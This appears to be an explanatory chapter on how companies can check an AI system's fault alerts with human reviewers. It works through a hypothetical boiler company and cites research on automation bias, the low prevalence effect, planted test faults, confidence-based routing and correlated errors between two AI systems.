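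In monitoring, a company has to compare people and AI on the items that people review. The boiler company's AI is right about 99% of all reports, which its staff could hardly match. But the reviewers see only the alerts, and just 15% of these are real. The reviewers judge 91% of the alerts correctly, so they are much better than the AI on these items, like the participants who identified birds. If a vial classifier's rejections were nearly always right, the case would be more like the hotel reviews, and letting an inspector overrule the classifier might make the results worse.

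Automation bias would still be expensive for the boiler company, because a reviewer who approved every alert would cost €392 a day and prevent no visits. Milder bias would matter less. A reviewer who wrongly approved half the false alarms would still prevent 50 visits, worth €4,000.

These 106 experiments mostly predate current AI systems. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis that covers generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, and human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in these the combinations scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Better AI models have apparently not solved this problem.

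The new analysis has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The pooled experiments also cover many kinds of work, including creative tasks such as writing, so the average cannot predict how well people will check alerts. A reviewer at the boiler company can also phone the customer, unlike a participant who judges a photograph.

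In the 2024 analysis, an AI's explanation of its answer made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI explained its answer. The 2026 comparison was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways.

### Planting known faults

Several remedies for the low prevalence effect have failed. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (*Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, 2010) split each display in half, but this did not help. Other researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but according to Becker and colleagues, this did not even make the search more thorough.

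Becker's own remedy was to plant extra targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. A tenth of the 250 real displays contained a T, and the students received no feedback on their answers. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the session or in one batch. Every scattered display contained a T, as did half of those in the batch. With either method, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

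In another experiment, with 32 students and two kinds of target, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at items resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often, but did not examine more items. When the researchers planted only one of two targets, in an experiment with 160 students, detection of the other did not improve. A company that plants only pressure faults should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing gas leaks, and it cannot plant faults that nobody has thought of.

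Airports in many countries already use planted targets. Software inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and notifies screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. Becker and colleagues note that the main purpose so far has been to train and monitor staff, so any direct effect on detection would be an extra benefit.

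In an earlier experiment, bursts of common targets also improved detection but increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A company that plants faults should therefore measure needless actions as well as misses.

The number of planted items matters too. Becker and colleagues planted one for every five real displays in the first experiment and one for every three in the second. At the lower rate, the boiler company would plant 24 false fault reports among its alerts each day, adding two hours to the day's review. After a month it would have 720 test results and could estimate the reviewers' detection rate to within about two percentage points. The company would also have to make sure no technician drives out to a planted fault.

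Planting known faults would change the work more for people who check unflagged reports. If the company added 20 to the daily sample of 198, about one report in 11 would contain a fault, instead of one in 5,000.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers cannot copy the AI's answer if they have not seen it, but those who receive only alerts know the answer as soon as an item arrives. The boiler company could hide it by mixing the alerts with an equal number of unflagged reports. Its reviewers would then need 19.6 hours to check 236 items, and the share of items that were real faults would fall from 15% to less than 8%. Adding unflagged reports to reduce automation bias would therefore make the low prevalence effect worse.

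Hiding only the AI's explanation would take less work. The reviewer would see the boiler's pressure record, write down a probable cause, and then compare it with the AI's. When the web shop's payments failed, an engineer working this way might have opened the bank's status page before reading the AI's claim that the 14:00 release was to blame.

The benefit is plausible, but the experiments described here do not establish it. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare people who answered before seeing the AI's answer with those who answered afterwards. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search the same display reduced the low prevalence effect and another in which it did not. The company should try the method on known faults before paying for it every day.

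### Using the AI's confidence

A company can show reviewers the AI system's confidence score for each alert or use the score to decide which alerts need a reviewer. Showing the score made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

Using the score to sort alerts gives people and software separate tasks, and the evidence for separating tasks is slightly better. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance. In those, people and AI together scored 0.22 above the better of the two alone, a gain that could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided some of the work did better than those that did not, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not prove the division caused the improvement.

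Suppose the boiler company's 20 highest-scoring alerts include 15 real faults. The company sends technicians to these boilers at once, and reviewers check the other 98 alerts, which include three real faults. Compared with reviewing every alert, this saves 1.7 hours but leads to 4.5 more needless visits. The reviewers also have fewer true alerts to reject by mistake, so the extra misses fall from 0.9 to 0.15 a day. At the prices above, this is better than reviewing every alert if a missed fault costs more than about €370.

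However, only 3% of the alerts that reach the reviewers would now be real. If this raised the share of real alerts they wrongly reject from 5% to 30%, they would still reject 0.9 real alerts a day, and the company would miss as many as before. The scores also have to be accurate. If only five of the top 20 alerts were real, the company would make 15 needless visits a day based on alerts no one had reviewed.

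### Looking for faults that the AI missed

Random sampling finds missed faults too slowly to get many of them repaired, but it can be used to estimate how many the AI misses. In a year, the 2% sample would find about 15 missed faults, at a labour cost of about €240,000. Reviewers could then estimate that the AI misses about two faults a day, with a plausible range from just over one to about three and a half. As with the side-effect reports, a sudden rise in misses would take time to show up in a small sample.

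The reviewers may also overlook faults in the sample, which would make the AI seem better than it is. The company can correct for this by planting faults. If the reviewers find 70% of the planted faults, the company can divide the number of real faults they find by 0.7 to estimate the total in the sample. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to recognise as the real ones. Random sampling can also turn up kinds of fault that the company never thought to plant.

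A second AI could find missed faults faster than random sampling. Suppose it checks the 9,882 unflagged reports and, like the first AI, flags 90% of faults and 1% of everything else. It raises about 99 new false alarms, so reviewers need roughly 8.3 hours to check its alerts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first AI's, it finds 1.8 of the two missed faults, or one for about every five hours of review. If the two systems tend to miss the same faults, it might find only 0.4 a day, or one for every 21 hours of review. Random sampling takes 412 hours to find one.

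The company could also replace its reviewers with the second AI and act only when both systems flag a boiler. If the systems' errors were unrelated, needless actions would fall to about one a day, though misses would rise to 3.8. But the same unusual, harmless pressure reading may trigger a false alarm in both systems. If they shared half of their false alarms, about 50 needless actions would remain.

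When AI models from different companies agree, they may both be wrong. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI agent from another model family check the work of the agents that did the analysis, and it usually agreed with them. They caution that this does not prove the results correct, because models from different families can make similar mistakes.

A second human check may not catch what the first one missed. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) distinguishes misses that happen by chance from those that happen because the target is hard to find. A second look may correct the chance misses, but people are likely to miss the hard targets again. Two AI systems can also both miss a boiler fault if there is no sensor where it occurs. Adding a sensor there would help more than adding a third AI system.

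The company can test for shared errors by running both systems on 1,000 known faults. Suppose each system misses 100. If their errors are unrelated, they will both miss about ten of the same faults. If they both miss the same 80, the second system catches only a fifth of the faults that the first one misses. The test covers only known faults, so the company would still need some random sampling to find new kinds.
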